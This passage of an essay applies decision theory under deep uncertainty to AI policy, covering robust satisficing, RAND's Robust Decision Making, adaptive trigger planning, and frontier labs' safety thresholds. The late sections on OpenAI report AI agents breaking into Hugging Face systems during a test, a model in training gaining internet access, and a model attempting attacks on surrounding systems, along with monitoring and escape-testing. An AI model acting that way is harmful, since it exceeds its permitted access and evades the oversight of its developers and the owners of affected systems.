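Mogensen and Thorstad compare the priors to voters. Under Starr's rule each voter names one favourite, while under robust satisficing each voter approves every acceptable candidate and the one with the most approvals wins. The advantage of approval voting is that similar candidates don't take votes from each other. If the funder replaced Build with three slightly different versions that shared its 59 per cent equally, each would be best under about 20 per cent of priors, and Sprint would win under Starr's rule with 25 per cent. The approvals would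 hardly change. This advantage requires a fixed floor, because a standard based on regret would change with the list of candidates.

This argument favours approval voting over one rival. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that some other voting methods use no floor, and that one of those might be better still. They regard this as the greatest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing.

A Bayesian could also use the table to object to the proposal. Counting all priors equally amounts to treating them as equally probable, and their average gives each date a probability of one third. Savage argued that anyone who assigns probabilities to probabilities is committed to the average. The funder would then have ordinary probabilities, which the method was meant to do without, and the method would not choose Build even though Build has the highest expected value under them.

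The best reply is that if the evidence about AI is too thin to support any exact probability, then none of the priors is the correct one, and a count of them doesn't measure how likely each is to be correct. Mogensen and Thorstad offer this reply but doubt that it will persuade everyone. Analysts of deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply also fails when planners count scenarios instead of priors. Exactly one arrival date will turn out to be true, so giving the dates equal weight looks very much like giving them equal probabilities.

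Robust satisficing is also hard to justify as a rule of thumb. People normally justify a rule of thumb by its results, and methods for decisions whose effects last for decades have produced hardly any. The 2020 paper therefore looked for a theoretical justification instead.

Thorstad has since defended the rule-of-thumb view of the methods. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* argues that robust decision making, like a typical heuristic, leaves out relevant information to concentrate on what matters most and gives detailed guidance on how to search for options and revise a model. His example is the estuary wall that protects London from flooding. The planners could not determine from climate models how high the Thames would rise by 2100, but an institution has the resources to test many wall heights against many futures, and it must be able to explain its decision to taxpayers. These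 reasons also apply to a ministry planning for AI, but they apply less to a student, who has no staff for such an analysis and does not have to justify decisions to the public.

*Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) relies on a distinction between procedural rationality, which concerns how people deliberate, and substantive rationality, which concerns what they choose. A funder can follow a sensible procedure without knowing whether its choice was the best available.

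A Bayesian who maximises expected value can also choose Split in the funder's example. If the funder gives the two advisers equal weight, the expected values are 5.97 for Sprint, 6.05 for Build and 6.58 for Split. The weights can be very rough, because Split is best as long as the adviser with equal probabilities gets between 7 and 81 per cent of the weight. Diminishing returns can also favour Split. If the payoffs measured completed research and its value were proportional to the square root of the amount completed, Split would be best even with equal probabilities for the three dates.

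A defender of the norm can answer that advisers who disagree about dates may also disagree about how much weight each adviser deserves. That is a serious problem for a parliament, but people usually find it easier to agree that a weight lies between 7 and 81 per cent than on one number. The rule-of-thumb view can therefore explain most of the appeal of Split without a new theory of rationality. The norm is most plausible for unforeseen dangers, to which nobody can assign a weight. The published version of *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) mentions the idea that a plan that is satisfactory in every known scenario is also more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones, without endorsing it.

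### Ord's warning about regret

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin published in August 2026, Ord includes minimising regret instead of maximising impact in a list of 14 common mistakes. He mostly means the feeling of regret rather than the formal decision rule. People avoid some projects because they dread spending years on work that AI then makes obsolete. But feeling foolish afterwards doesn't show that the decision was wrong. As with the book in his Forethought essay, the chance that AI arrives first matters little if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative.

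Minimax regret can support Ord's view. If Build's payoffs are multiplied by ten, to 0, 90 and 120, its largest regret is still only 10, while Split's rises to 113, so minimax regret favours Build. Maximin still favours Split, because it does not count Build's payoffs at the later dates. Ord's complaint therefore applies to maximin, and to people who think only of the regret they would feel in 2028 and forget the regret of having missed a great opportunity in 2045.

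With the original payoffs, a cautious funder who chooses Split gives up at most 0.33 in expected value if either adviser is right. But if arrival in 2028 has a one-in-five chance and the later dates share the rest equally, Build is worth 8.4 and Split only 6.8, so the funder gives up almost a fifth of the value the money could have achieved.

Ord also thinks individuals needn't hedge as long as the whole community does. One person can work on projects for early arrival while another founds an institution for the 2040s. Split comes out ahead in the funder's table partly because a budget is easy to divide. A career is harder to divide, and someone who spends half of it on each kind of work may do neither well.

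### The asymmetry argument

Officials often hear a shorter argument that seems to avoid probabilities: governments should prepare for AI to arrive early, because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues present both sides in their April 2026 RAND report.

The argument for preparing early is that if transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and nobody was ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvised, and countries with a more coherent strategy could take the lead. If it arrived in 2050 instead, a government that had started preparing in the 2020s would have paid early for specialists, testing facilities and monitoring, all of which would be useful anyway.

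Against it, they point out that the same money could have gone to present problems or to beneficial uses of AI. Badly designed early regulation could favour large companies over start-ups, hold back open-source development and hamper the use of AI for defence. Officials who fear blame may give too little weight to the drawbacks of acting early, because a disaster the government had failed to prepare for would be far more visible than inventions that researchers never pursued.

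The report gives no figures for either kind of loss, so it can't show that the asymmetry exists. The funder's table has no such asymmetry, since Build loses 10 if AI arrives in 2028 and Sprint loses 10 if AI arrives in 2045. Preparing for early arrival can also leave a country with too few trained people later.

Even a real asymmetry doesn't determine how much to spend. Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument can justify almost any level of precautionary spending, because someone can defend each extra measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe. To illustrate this with another invented example, suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving early and each unit of preparation costs 1. The first unit would prevent losses of 40 if AI arrived early, and each further unit would prevent half as much as the one before.

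| Unit of preparation | Loss prevented if AI arrives early | Expected benefit of this unit | Expected benefit of all units so far | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Second | 20 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Third | 10 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| Fourth | 5 | 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Fifth | 2.5 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 5 |

The government should stop after the third or fourth unit, because the fifth costs twice as much as the loss it is expected to prevent. But comparing total benefit with total cost would justify every unit before the sixteenth. If the possible loss is human extinction and someone gives it an infinite value, even that limit disappears.

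Sarma and colleagues would resolve the dispute by looking for actions that are useful in many scenarios, such as building the expertise to evaluate AI systems. The asymmetry argument is unnecessary for those actions. If the ministry's testing body is worth its cost whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, nobody has to settle which date is more likely. But the ministry still has to decide how large the body should be, and for that it needs to know how much ten more inspectors would add.

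Their report nevertheless relies on the asymmetry when it discusses security. There, it advises governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being surprised by a dangerous capability would be much worse than opening a testing facility too soon. The argument is most convincing here, because the cost of the facility is limited and fairly easy to estimate.

The case for acting without agreed probabilities is weaker for measures that do harm if AI arrives late. Suppose a law that requires a licence to train large models would bring a benefit of 20 if transformative AI arrived early and a loss of 2 if it arrived late. The law is worth passing if the chance of early arrival is above 2/22, or about 9 per cent. Advisers who put that chance at 15 and 50 per cent can both support the law without settling their differences. If their estimates are 5 and 15 per cent, they have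 to settle them, because the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold even though the possible benefit is ten times the possible loss.

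## Searching thousands of simulated futures for a plan's weak points

The advisers on the licensing law knew which probability to argue about, because the law could go wrong only if AI arrived late. Most plans depend on many uncertain things, and it is rarely obvious which combination would make them fail. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) to find such combinations by computer. Analysts run a plan through thousands of simulated futures, pick out the ones in which it fails, and look for a few conditions that the failures share. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), planners use the method for water resources, energy and coastal resilience.

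RDM reverses the order of predict-then-act. Analysts start with a plan that somebody already favours and ask what would have to be true for it to fail. People use forecasts only at the end, to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to justify changing the plan. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for preferring this order. The first is that when a policy rests on one agreed prediction, its advocates are tempted to sound surer of the evidence than they are. The second is that people can often agree on what to do while disagreeing about the facts that would justify it.

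### Running the plan

Suppose the ministry wants to find the weak points in its plan for an AI testing body. Its analysts begin with four lists:

1. **Uncertainties** outside the ministry's control, each with a range but no probabilities. The doubling time of AI's time horizon might be anywhere from 2 to 12 months, and the body might take 1 to 3.5 years to build. Companies might or might not give inspectors access to their models.
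2. **Options** within its control, such as how many people to hire, when to start and whether to rent computers or buy them.
3. **Relationships** that connect the first two lists to results. In the simplest case, dangerous systems are seven doublings away, so the ministry has seven times the doubling time to open its doors.
4. **Measures of success**, here the cost and whether the body is working before the dangerous systems arrive.

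The computer then draws 1,000 combinations of the uncertain quantities. Analysts usually use a Latin hypercube sample, which cuts every range into 1,000 equal slices, uses each slice once and combines the slices at random. This covers every range fully with few runs. The analysts test each version of the plan in the same 1,000 futures and mark the runs in which it fails. They must first define failure, for example as opening too late. Some use regret instead, and then a rejected option can change the result, as the academy did for the funder.

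The procedure resembles the Monte Carlo simulations behind the timelines forecasts, but RDM analysts spread the runs evenly to avoid missing anything, however likely they think each future is. So if the ministry's plan fails in 200 of the 1,000 futures, that doesn't mean it has a 20 per cent chance of failing.

### Finding the conditions for failure

A list of 200 failures is of little use to a minister. In the next step, called scenario discovery, analysts look for a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. The description is a "box", a set of limits on a few of the uncertain quantities. Suppose the box "doubling time under five months and build time over two years" contains 180 of the futures, and the plan fails in 150 of those. Two measures describe how good the box is:

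coverage = failures in the box / all failures = 150/200 = 75%

density = failures in the box / all futures in the box = 150/180 = 83%

Coverage is the share of the plan's failures that fall inside the box. Density is the share of simulated futures inside the box in which the plan fails.

To find boxes, analysts generally use the patient rule induction method, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. The algorithm starts with a box that contains every future. It tries cutting a thin slice, often 5 per cent of the futures, from the top or bottom of each quantity's range, and keeps the cut that leaves the highest density. The first cut might remove the futures with the slowest doubling times, in which the plan never fails, and raise the density from 20 to 21 per cent. The algorithm then repeats the step on the smaller box. The method is "patient" because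 an early cut that turns out badly costs only a few futures. The ministry's analysts would get a sequence of boxes like this:

| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Doubling under 8 months, build over 1.5 years | 480 | 188 | 94% | 39% |
| Doubling under 5 months, build over 2 years | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
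| Doubling under 4 months, build over 2.5 years | 80 | 76 | 38% | 95% |

Analysts use their judgement to choose a box from the sequence. The second box would include many futures in which the ministry's plan works, and the last would leave out most of the failures. A box should also be easy to explain, so analysts drop any limit that barely improves it. With dozens of uncertain quantities, some will look important by chance. So Benjamin Bryant and Lempert, who set out these measures in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), repeat the search on random parts of the sample and distrust limits that don't reappear. To describe the 50 failures outside the box, analysts can remove the futures inside it and search again.

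Some of the errors come from the shape of the box, which limits each quantity separately. Whether the facility opens before the seven doublings are over depends on the doubling time and the build time together. With a doubling time of 4.8 months and a build time of 2.1 years, it opens about eight months early, although that future is inside the box. With 5.5 months and 3.4 years, it opens two months late, although that future is outside the box. A slanting boundary would fit better, but "fast progress and slow construction" is easier to remember and act on.

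### Changing the plan and running it again

The ministry can now look for a way to reduce the failures in the box. It might set up a small temporary team with borrowed staff while it builds the permanent body. Suppose this cuts the failures in the box from 150 to 60 but leaves the 50 failures outside it unchanged. The analysts then search the remaining 110 failures and may find that most occur when companies refuse access, which more staff would not fix. They repeat this process until the remaining weaknesses are too unlikely to matter or too expensive to fix.

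Probabilities become useful at this point. The temporary team lowers the failure rate in the box by 50 percentage points, from 83 to 33 per cent. If a failure costs 100 and the team costs 10, the team is worth having when the chance of being in the box is above 20 per cent. An adviser who puts that chance at 25 per cent and one who puts it at 60 per cent can both support it. Two of METR's three trend lines have doubling times below five months, so much of the argument depends on whether the ministry can build the body in under two years, which its own officials know more about than any AI forecaster.

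In a newer version, many-objective robust decision making, software also generates revised plans. It combines and alters plans over many rounds and keeps those that no other plan beats on every measure. It would drop a plan that costs more than the temporary team and fails more often. Officials then choose among the remaining plans, without having to decide in advance how much money avoiding a failure is worth.

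### The Colorado River study

RDM's track record comes from problems such as water supply. Lempert and colleagues mention an evaluation of Costa Rica's climate commitments and a study of the Colorado River by the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the water. RAND's analysts described the Colorado River study in *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, 2013).

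The analysts had 1,959 possible sequences of river flow, derived from gauge records, tree rings and climate models. They combined these with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate, which gave 23,508 futures. They then looked for futures in which existing policy would fail. It failed, for example, if the upstream states could not send enough water past Lee Ferry, the point that divides the basin, or if Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, fell below 1,000 feet above sea level.

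| Failure | Long-term average flow | Driest eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Too little water passes Lee Ferry | Below 13.8 million acre-feet a year | Average below 11.2 million |
| Lake Mead falls below 1,000 feet | Below 15 million acre-feet a year | Average below 13 million |

A million acre-feet is about 1.2 cubic kilometres. The river had averaged roughly 15 million acre-feet a year over the previous century, so Lake Mead was in danger even without a drier climate, and the states did not have to agree on a climate model to see that danger. The first failure occurred only if the average flow fell well below the historical one. The study then tested four packages of measures, drawn from more than 150 proposals. Conservation in towns and on farms was needed in most of the futures where problems arose, so it was a sensible place to start.

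Since 2000 the river's natural flow has averaged roughly 12.5 million acre-feet a year, and in 2022 Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet, its lowest level since the 1930s, so the analysts had examined the right kind of danger. It is much harder to establish whether the study led the states to manage the river better, because nobody knows what they would have done without it. Lempert and colleagues, who helped develop two of these methods, call such applications successful, but their examples are mainly evidence that governments are willing to use the methods.

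### How far the method has reached AI

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete RDM analysis of an AI policy. In 2023 a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum described what one might contain. The uncertainties would include the speed of capability gains, companies' spending on computing power and the public's willingness to push back. Governments could require audits, monitor the chip supply chain or license developers, and the measures of success would range from safety to the cost of compliance. The proposal favoured an agent-based model, in which simulated companies, regulators and citizens follow their own rules and react to one another, but it included no working model or results. Three years later, advocates were still proposing that somebody write the software or start a consultancy for AI policy organisations, and they doubted that those organisations would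 have time to use it.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends using RDM to decide which emergency capabilities a government should fund, since any broad set of AI scenarios would call for more capabilities than the government could afford. It proposes favouring capabilities that are useful in many futures or that protect cheaply against the worst ones. The paper does not apply RDM itself.

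*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) starts from an existing plan, which is all of a university's published rules that apply to AI. It holds the rules fixed and considers increasingly capable AI systems until the rules no longer provide a complete response. This identifies the point at which they fall short and why, which the university can use to rewrite a particular rule. Because the method relies on documents instead of simulation, it raises capability step by step and can't search for unexpected combinations of conditions. A complete set of rules might also fail in practice if nobody follows them.

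*The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) explores a model of science funding with a Latin hypercube sample of 5,000 futures, varying 35 parameters and two starting conditions. The aim was to check whether patterns found in a few chosen scenarios also organised the model's behaviour as a whole, rather than to find where a particular policy would fail. The space of possible futures in such models is very large. Even if each of the 37 quantities could only be high or low, there would be 137 billion combinations.

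Cook and Corlouer's model of spending on AI safety could probably support an RDM analysis with little extra work, since Cook has already run it with random inputs. An RDM analyst would take a funder's actual spending rate, such as 3 per cent a year, and search for the conditions under which that rate leads to disaster.

For now, the advice to governments is mostly qualitative. Sarma and colleagues warn that many of the preparations they propose may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. The same weakness appears when fast progress is combined with slow construction. A simulation could estimate how slow preparations can be before they fail, and which would fail first.

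### Objections to the method

Critics point out that analysts choose the ranges, which determine much of the result. If the ministry's analysts had let the doubling time vary only from 2 to 7 months, the box would contain about 360 of the 1,000 futures and 300 failures. The same plan would then fail in at least 30 per cent of futures instead of 20. The density of the box would still be 83 per cent, so the objection applies much more to the total count of failures than to the conditions for failure. A range that is too narrow does more harm. An analyst who had taken METR's seven-month trend and allowed two months either way would never have simulated a doubling time under five months, and would have missed the plan's main weakness.

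The usual remedy is to start with wide ranges and let other people challenge them. In a discussion of the forum post *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, its author also suggests using scenarios written by experts, as climate researchers do, and letting the people affected help choose them. Involving more people makes it harder for one analyst to rig the results, but the whole group can still overlook the same possibility.

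A Bayesian will object that counting failed runs treats all the futures as equally probable, the same objection made to counting priors in the debate over robust satisficing. Practitioners answer that they use the counts to locate the danger and ask about its probability afterwards. This only partly meets the objection, because the ministry's 20 per cent threshold assumed that the temporary team lowers the failure rate in the box by 50 percentage points, a figure that came from counting every future in the box equally. Someone who thinks the milder futures in the box are more likely should use a different threshold. Analysts can test how much this matters by weighting the runs differently for each adviser, without running the model again. If every set of weights favours the temporary team, the ministry can go ahead.

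The hardest objection to using this method for AI is that nobody may be able to model how people and governments would respond. The Colorado analysts had a century of measurements and a simulation of dams and canals, which are well understood. A model of AI governance would need rules for how Chinese officials respond to an American licensing law, or how voters react to mass unemployment. Few of those rules have been tested, and a quantity such as "willingness to push back" has no agreed unit. Thousands of runs would then test a plan only against the modeller's assumptions, which may be wrong.

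Lempert (2025) argues for using several models instead of one, and for having experts, decision-makers and the public work through the results together. An analyst could test the ministry's plan in two models that make different assumptions about how companies behave. A weakness that appears in both models deserves attention, while a weakness that appears in only one helps the ministry identify which assumption about companies to investigate. If neither model reveals a weakness, the ministry has learned much less, because both may omit the same thing.

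The method is therefore most likely to work on narrow questions. To check the timetable for its testing body, the ministry needs only a range of doubling times and records of how long similar agencies took to open, both of which it can get. But a simulation of whether the deal in Plan A would survive until 2040 would depend almost entirely on rules for how two governments treat each other, which neither government could check in advance.

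## Plans that change when indicators move

A ministry that knows which conditions would make its plan fail does not have to fix every weakness today. It can wait to see whether those conditions arise, if it knows how it would respond and would still have time to do so. Dutch researchers turned this idea into a planning method in the 2013 paper *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, and the Netherlands has used the method to plan its flood protection.

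### Adaptive pathways

The method separates the level at which an action stops being enough from the date when that level is reached. A dike that protects against up to one metre of sea-level rise is inadequate beyond that, whether the sea reaches that level in 2070 or 2120. Engineers can estimate the level even if climate scientists disagree about the date.

For its AI testing body, the ministry would go through four steps:

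1. It begins with actions that are useful in every scenario, such as hiring a few specialists to test AI models on ordinary computers.
2. It works out when each action will stop being enough. Suppose the specialists can no longer work safely once AI systems can finish software projects of one work-month by themselves, because such a system might break out of an ordinary computer.
3. It prepares the next action and estimates how long that would take. A secure testing facility might take 18 months to build.
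4. It picks an indicator, such as METR's time horizon, and a trigger, the level at which construction must start.

The ministry usually has more than one possible next action. It could rent secure space from a company instead of building its own, which would be faster but might leave it dependent on a firm it is supposed to inspect. Analysts draw the possible sequences of actions like the lines on a metro map, to show where the ministry could still switch from one sequence to another and which early choices would rule out later ones.

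A planner can monitor the outside force that threatens the plan, such as the sea level, or the damage the plan is meant to prevent, such as flooding. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) point out that the outside force often gives an earlier and clearer signal, while damage may be more convincing to the people who have to act. In AI, a time horizon measures the outside force, and a break-in by an AI system is an example of damage.

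### The lead-time condition

The trigger has to be low enough for the ministry to finish the facility before AI reaches the danger level. Let *D* be the danger level, *X* the trigger, *L* the time needed to build the safeguard and *d* the indicator's doubling time. The indicator takes d × log₂(D/X) to rise from the trigger to the danger level, and this must be at least as long as the build:

d × log₂(D/X) ≥ L

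or, rearranged,

X ≤ D / 2^(L/d)

Every doubling during construction therefore halves the trigger. One work-month is 167 hours, and 18 months contain 2.6 doublings if the doubling time is seven months, 4.5 if it is four months and 6.2 if it is 89 days. The second column below gives the highest trigger that still leaves enough time.

| Doubling time | Trigger | With a three-month delay | With the delay, and readings as low as half the true value |
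|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 28 hours | 21 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 months | 7 hours | 4.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 89 days | 2 hours | 69 minutes | 35 minutes |

The third column allows for the delay between a company having a system and the ministry seeing a measurement of it. This delay adds to *L*. The last column allows for noise. If a reading might be only half the true value, the ministry has to halve the trigger again to be safe. But if a reading were twice the true value, the ministry would then start building two doubling times earlier than necessary.

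A planner can guard against a false alarm by waiting for a second reading. If that takes three months, the trigger has to be set lower to allow for the delay, by about a quarter if the indicator is doubling every seven months and by half if it is doubling every 89 days. On the faster trend, waiting to rule out a factor-of-two error therefore shifts the trigger by about as much as the error itself would.

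A more serious problem is that the ministry doesn't know *d*. The next table shows how long before or after AI reaches the danger level the facility would open if the ministry sets its trigger for one doubling time but the true one is different. The table leaves out delay and noise.

| Trigger | True doubling time 7 months | 4 months | 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | On time | 8 months late | 10 months late |
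| 7 hours | 14 months early | On time | 5 months late |
| 2 hours | 25 months early | 7 months early | On time |

The ministry can weigh opening early against opening late, as a company weighs surplus capacity against a shortage. It could also revise the trigger whenever the trend changes, but detecting a change takes several measurements, and if the trend is fast, building should have started by then.

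### When no usable trigger is left

By February 2026, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, AI had passed two of the three triggers in the first table. The third, 28 hours, is above the 16 hours at which METR's measurements stop being reliable. A ministry still waiting for a signal that month would have been too late under the two faster trends, and under the slowest it could not have relied on METR's measurements to tell when AI reached the trigger.

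The lead-time condition also gives the longest a build could still have taken. The horizon needed 3.8 more doublings to grow from 12 hours to 167 hours. That would take 27 months if it doubled every seven months, 15 months if it doubled every four months, and 11 months if it doubled every 89 days. An 18-month project that started immediately would have finished in time only on the slowest trend.

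The ministry can't change the doubling time, but it can shorten the build by choosing a site, designing the facility, getting planning permission and training staff before it knows whether it will need the facility. If that cuts the remaining work to six months, the triggers become 92, 59 and 40 hours. The highest is then 2.3 times the lowest, instead of 12 times, so the ministry's choice of trend matters much less. Haasnoot and colleagues similarly suggest beginning studies and preparations when early signals are still weak, well before anyone is sure the next action will be necessary.

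All three new triggers are beyond what METR can measure well, so the ministry would need another indicator. According to Sarma and colleagues, the most relevant early sign of a rapid acceleration is the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves. AI companies are best placed to measure this share, but they may not want to publish it unless their competitors do too.

If no indicator gives enough warning, the ministry can still prepare to withstand a surprise. In a podcast from RAND (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller compare the development of advanced AI to going down unmapped rapids, where the crew can't see far ahead and mainly has to keep the boat upright. They want the United States to invest in resilience, which gives leaders more time to decide after something has gone wrong. The ministry can make such investments without waiting for a trigger, but it has to start paying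 for them immediately and keep paying even if AI develops slowly.

### Which policies need a trigger

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timelines. They consider expertise in evaluating AI systems, trend tracking, and forums for international coordination worth having in every scenario. Other policies make sense only under a particular assumption about when AI will arrive. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if it will arrive soon, and a wait-and-see approach to the workforce makes sense if it won't. Governments should state these assumptions and set conditions for reconsidering them.

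The RAND report also matches areas of policy to different signals:

| Area | What should prompt action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability, before the system is on sale | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists |
| Research, infrastructure and talent | Nothing, because the work should be continuous | Programmes take years to mature, and stopping and restarting them is costly |
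| Jobs and education | Displacement, changes in wages and changes in productivity | Governments can measure these effects and adjust to them |

As Sarma and colleagues recognise, the last row conflicts with the lead-time condition unless the government has prepared. A government may start paying for retraining when it sees people losing their jobs, but setting up the programmes and finding room in the budget takes years of legislative and administrative work. If displacement becomes severe within one year of the first visible signs and a new benefit system takes three years to create, job losses can trigger higher payments only through a system that already exists.

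The report suggests triggers for reassessing plans, such as an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. But it warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations, reached top scores on tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, and gained users very quickly, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues explain this partly by noting that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what it means when AI crosses one, and responses depend on circumstances nobody foresaw.

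This history is weaker evidence against automatic triggers than it seems. Governments did nothing when an AI passed a bar examination, but few, if any, had promised to act. A threshold with an action already attached would be a better test, and several AI companies have adopted such thresholds in their safety frameworks.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In adaptive planning terms, the next capability level was the danger level, and the pause was the action to take if a safeguard wasn't ready.

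On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed this commitment. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it mentioned stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on disclosure, with a public safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for external review. It also includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

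The argument about competitors is reasonable, since a company that stops alone gives up its influence and may not make the world safer. But it is a better argument for a firm promise to pause if named rivals also pause than for no firm promise at all. The danger of pausing alone was also foreseeable in 2023. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic had already allowed for lower safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them, and calls this a relaxation of commitments.

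Anthropic could make the change because it had written the rule itself. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework, and the company lists three further versions between the beginning of April and the end of May. Adaptive planners recommend regular revision, which is sensible when the evidence changes this fast. But it also means that outsiders can't rely on a particular trigger still being in place when AI reaches it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

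### OpenAI's thresholds and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, has High and Critical thresholds for several dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal.

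OpenAI gives its own accounts of 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports how long the September stoppage lasted.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored them case by case; paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
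| 7 August | After tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that it was Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level | Announced a release with the most advanced cyber capabilities limited to a group of testers |
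| 20 September | A model in training got limited internet access through a configuration flaw | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days |

The threshold did have an effect. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August and announced a partial pause the next day, without waiting for the final designation. But reaching the threshold required stronger safeguards, not an end to development. Twenty-five days after the first announcement, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release. The company made both decisions itself. Some of its evidence is encouraging. In tests that imitated the July incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. But these are the company's own tests, and a model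 that behaves well in a simulated incident may behave differently in a real one.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, so its models went from High to Critical in about seven months. A safeguard that takes longer than that to build would not have been ready by Critical if OpenAI had started it when its models reached High. The company strengthened its protections with each release in between, but it still had to hold back training in August so they could catch up. It reports great cost and delays, and estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored activity uses.

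The July break-in happened before OpenAI had designated any model as Critical, and it did not involve Astra. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied the same monitoring to every training and testing run in which models used tools. A capability threshold could not have revealed this gap. OpenAI needed an indicator of how well its own research systems were protected, such as the share of runs it monitored or the results of attempts to break out of those systems. It has since extended the monitoring and now has teams of its strongest models regularly test whether they can escape.

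The two-week pause in training and the 11-day stoppage both followed actual incidents. The August measures are harder to attribute, because OpenAI cites both the July incident and the results for Astra as reasons for slowing down. This pattern fits the observation by Haasnoot and colleagues that damage convinces people more than an early signal does. Waiting for damage before acting is a poor way to control a dangerous technology, because somebody has to suffer the damage first. Hugging Face could recover from a break-in, but a first incident with a biological weapon might leave no chance to learn from it.

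OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a less improvised procedure. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. It has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, because meeting the company's standards required more time. This is stronger evidence of restraint than a written threshold, since holding back a finished model costs a company sales. But the decision remains with OpenAI and its board, and a future board could decide differently.

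### Binding commitments or discretion

A binding commitment matters most when a company most wants to break it. In 2023, a company could easily promise to pause at some future level of capability. By 2026, pausing could mean losing customers to a rival while paying for idle machines. Mengesha argues that companies resist precise triggers for this reason, since vague ones preserve their freedom under competitive pressure and their bargaining power with regulators.

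Commitments also help everyone else to plan. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to pay into a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know the threshold for avoiding it, contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. He proposes a public register where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance. Each plan would state what would prompt action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. Organisations could also post a bond that they would forfeit if they failed to act. The bond would have to be worth more than the organisation expected to save by ignoring its trigger.

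Deciding in advance also saves time. If the ministry needs six months of debate after AI reaches the trigger, the new capacity will take 24 months to build instead of 18. With a four-month doubling time, the ministry would then have to lower the trigger from about 7 hours to about 2.6 hours.

The case for discretion is that nobody can write a good rule for an event they don't understand yet. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed its research work item by item and moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. A rule written in 2023 would probably have stopped too much or too little. Mengesha favours commitments but warns that false alarms damage the system's credibility and create pressure to weaken its standards. The Dutch flood planners also keep some discretion. When new studies suggested that the sea might rise faster than their scenarios assumed, they commissioned more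 research and left the construction timetable unchanged. They had time to do this because the sea rises over decades, whereas AI may go through one or two doublings during six months of further research.

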